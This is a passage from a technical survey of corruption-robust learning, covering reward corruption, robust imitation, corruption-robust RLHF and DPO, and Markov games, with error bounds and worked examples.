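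The average reward helps explain these results. At δ = 64, it falls to 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times its true value and keeps the right sign, but the reward's mean square is 42 times as large, so the signal is much noisier. At δ = 100, the average is slightly negative, and in a separate demonstration at that setting, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. Every test used the same ε, so the results provide little evidence about the exponent of ε in the error rate.

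### Corrupted demonstrations

Sometimes the learner has no rewards, only a record of what an expert did in each state. *Behaviour cloning* picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s). This loss has no upper limit, so a few recorded actions that the expert would never take can dominate the average.

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) replace the average with a *median of means*. They divide the N records at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) records. This gives at least 3εN batches, so the εN corrupted records can affect at most a third of them. With 60,000 records and ε = 0.05, for example, there are 10,000 batches of six, and the 3,000 corrupted records can affect at most 30% of them. To compare two policies, the learner computes the difference between their average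 losses in each batch and takes the median. It picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival.

The theorem bounds the squared total variation distance between the learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this is of order ε. The loss in value is then of order

√ε/(1−γ)².

The factor 1/(1−γ)² reflects compounding mistakes, since one wrong action can lead to states the expert never visited. Perfect optimisation is also a strong assumption, because the objective is not convex. The practical algorithm is a heuristic that takes gradient steps on the median batch.

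A learner can avoid the square-root rate if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Imitation is then a classification problem, so the policy that disagrees with the data least often errs on at most a 2ε fraction of the expert's states, though finding that policy can be computationally hard. Its loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)² if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2, and the maximum possible loss is 10. The square-root bound with its constant set to 1 is also 10, and therefore useless.

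Liu and colleagues tested their heuristic on four simulated robots with ε up to 20%. They corrupted the actions in randomly chosen records, setting them either to the limits of the allowed range or to random values within it. The heuristic performed almost as well as behaviour cloning on clean data, while ordinary behaviour cloning failed. At 15% corruption, ordinary behaviour cloning still failed when the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 records.

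### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces numerical rewards with comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, and chooses the better one. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and r(τ) is its total reward. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, the probability of choosing τ₁ is

1/(1 + exp(−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%.

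An adversary who controls an ε share of the labels for one pair can shift the observed frequency p by about ε, and therefore the inferred difference in reward by about ε/(p(1 − p)). For ε = 0.01, the inferred difference shifts by 0.04 when p is 50% and by 0.21 when p is 95%. When p is 99%, the adversary can flip every dissenting label, which makes the inferred difference infinite. Theorems therefore assume a limit on how far apart rewards can be, and their constants can grow exponentially with that limit.

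*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., first circulated in 2024 and revised in July 2026) gives three guarantees for linear MDPs. The adversary may inspect all the comparisons and change both the trajectories and the labels in an ε fraction of them. This is usually called strong contamination, although the paper's term is Huber contamination. The table shows only the dependence on ε.

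| What the data cover | Method | Suboptimality gap | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | Trimmed maximum likelihood | ε·exp(√(log(1/ε))) | 0.002 |
| The target policy, by relative condition number | Subgradients estimated from values | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| The target policy, by generalised coverage ratio | Primal-dual | √ε | 0.01 |

All three methods begin with *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which searches for the reward coefficients θ and the (1 − ε)N comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. An exact search is hard, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons most likely under the current θ and refitting θ to them. It stops when the likelihood improves by less than ε². If trajectories may also be corrupted, the learner first filters and rescales their features.

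Full coverage here means the differences between the two trajectories' features vary in every direction. If the two trajectories in every pair contain the same amount of some feature, the learner cannot learn that feature's reward from the comparisons.

The factor exp(√(log(1/ε))) is 8.5 at ε = 0.01, but it seems to be an artifact of the proof. The earlier argument for least squares with bounded features also shows that ordinary maximum likelihood has a linear rate. If the feature differences have length at most L, even in corrupted records, and the log-likelihood has curvature at least m > 0 in every direction, the error in θ is at most of order Lε/m.

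In the next stage, the learner runs robust value iteration with the estimated rewards. Using these rewards changes the best achievable value by at most √(Hd) times the error in θ, where H is the horizon. The errors from the two stages add up, so the gap stays nearly linear in ε.

### How a better gradient recovers the square root

With partial coverage, the estimate of θ may be far off in directions that the data miss. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a set of rewards whose average log-likelihood is within about 6εH√d of the estimate's. The learner is pessimistic, so it searches this set for the rewards under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy. This problem is convex, so the learner can solve it by gradient descent on θ if it knows the gradient.

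The subgradient method treats robust value iteration as a black box that returns the best achievable value for any θ, with an error of up to f. It estimates a slope by comparing the values at two points a distance μ apart. Errors in the values add about f/μ to the error in the slope, and the distance between the points adds an error of about μ to the search. The best choice is μ = √f, which gives a total error of order √f. Under partial coverage, f is of order √ε, so the total error is of order ε^(1/4).

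This second root comes from using a fast search, since an exhaustive search of the set would find the lowest value to within about 2f. Even the fast search, a subgradient method, calls value iteration about 3 × 10¹² times with ten features, a horizon of 10, ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1.

The primal-dual method computes the slope directly instead of comparing values, which avoids a second square root in the error. In a linear MDP, the slope of the best achievable value is the average feature vector along the best policy's path. Mandal and colleagues write the control problem as a linear program whose unknowns include these averages, and solve it by alternating gradient steps on the program and its dual. They estimate each gradient with a robust mean estimator, and the method returns both a policy and a slope with errors of order √ε.

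The improvement requires a different coverage assumption. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and let v be the target policy's average feature vector. The *generalised coverage ratio* ν is an upper bound on ‖Σ⁻¹v‖². Neither a bounded ν nor a bounded relative condition number implies the other, so the two rates are for slightly different problems.

If the learner can assume only a bounded relative condition number, √ε is also the best possible error rate for preference data. In the dose example, suppose an ε share of the comparisons are between a full dose and no dose, and the rest compare no dose with itself. The adversary can make the outcome of every informative comparison look like a fair coin toss, so the earlier argument again gives a loss of order √ε.

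In this example ν is about 2/ε, so it does not settle the case of bounded ν. When ν is bounded, a linear rate is possible in at least one simple setting, a one-step problem with clean features and numerical rewards between 0 and 1. In that setting, corruption changes the estimated value of the target policy by at most ε√ν, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz step that gives the ε penalty. A learner that penalises whole policies then loses at most 2ε√ν. Whether a linear rate extends to long episodes and preference data is open.

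### Several agents

In a *Markov game*, several agents act in the same environment and each has its own reward. Nika and colleagues study preference data in which every comparison has one label per agent. They aim to learn a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. They measure error by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

With full coverage, trimmed maximum likelihood again gives a nearly linear rate. The weaker assumption is *unilateral coverage*, meaning that the data cover one equilibrium and every policy that differs from it only in one agent's behaviour. Data on the equilibrium alone is not enough, because the learner could not tell whether an agent would gain by deviating.

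The primal-dual method has no known counterpart for such games. Nika and colleagues instead reach a √ε error rate by making two substitutions in the search for the worst plausible rewards.

1. The learner needs the slope of its own policy's Nash gap. For any plausible rewards, that gap differs from the equilibrium's gap by at most order √ε, so the learner can use the equilibrium's gap instead.
2. The learner does not know the equilibrium. It therefore replaces the slope of the equilibrium's gap with the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data, which a robust mean estimator finds to within order √ε.

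This gradient is biased even with unlimited data. It does not depend on the current rewards, so it points in the same direction at every step. Nika and colleagues prove that under unilateral coverage it is accurate enough to keep the Nash gap at order √ε. As in the primal-dual method, the learner does not have to estimate a slope from two inexact values.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, and this algorithm compares every joint policy. A second version keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, but computes a *coarse correlated equilibrium* instead. In this equilibrium, a coordinator randomises over joint actions, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the coordinator.

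### Corrupted labels in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models, fits the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model as the response's reward.

Much of the theory of robust DPO assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate. Such flips add no contamination term to the error, because the learner can correct for them. If 70% of people prefer a response and 10% of labels flip at random, the observed share is 66%, and the learner can solve for the original 70%. An adversary who chooses which 10% of the labels to flip can move the share to anything between 60% and 80%, and the learner cannot then recover the original share.

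Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proved that the suboptimality gap of DPO with randomly flipped preference labels shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improved this to n^(−1/2) for linear models. With a million comparisons and constants set to 1, the bound falls from 0.032 to 0.001. *SquareχPO* (2025) obtains n^(−1/2) for general function classes when the data cover only a single good policy, and it also allows Huber contamination of the labels. These exponents describe how the sampling error shrinks with n, so they are not comparable with the powers of ε in the work of Mandal and colleagues, whose adversary can also change the trajectories.

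Other methods do not assume a specific noise model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews methods that optimise for the worst distribution close to the data, and criticises standard versions as too conservative and often hard to optimise. *RoDiF* (2026) uses comparisons with corrupted labels to fine-tune diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. It treats each comparison as a cut that excludes every policy that disagrees with the label. If a learner enforces every cut, one wrong label excludes the correct policy.
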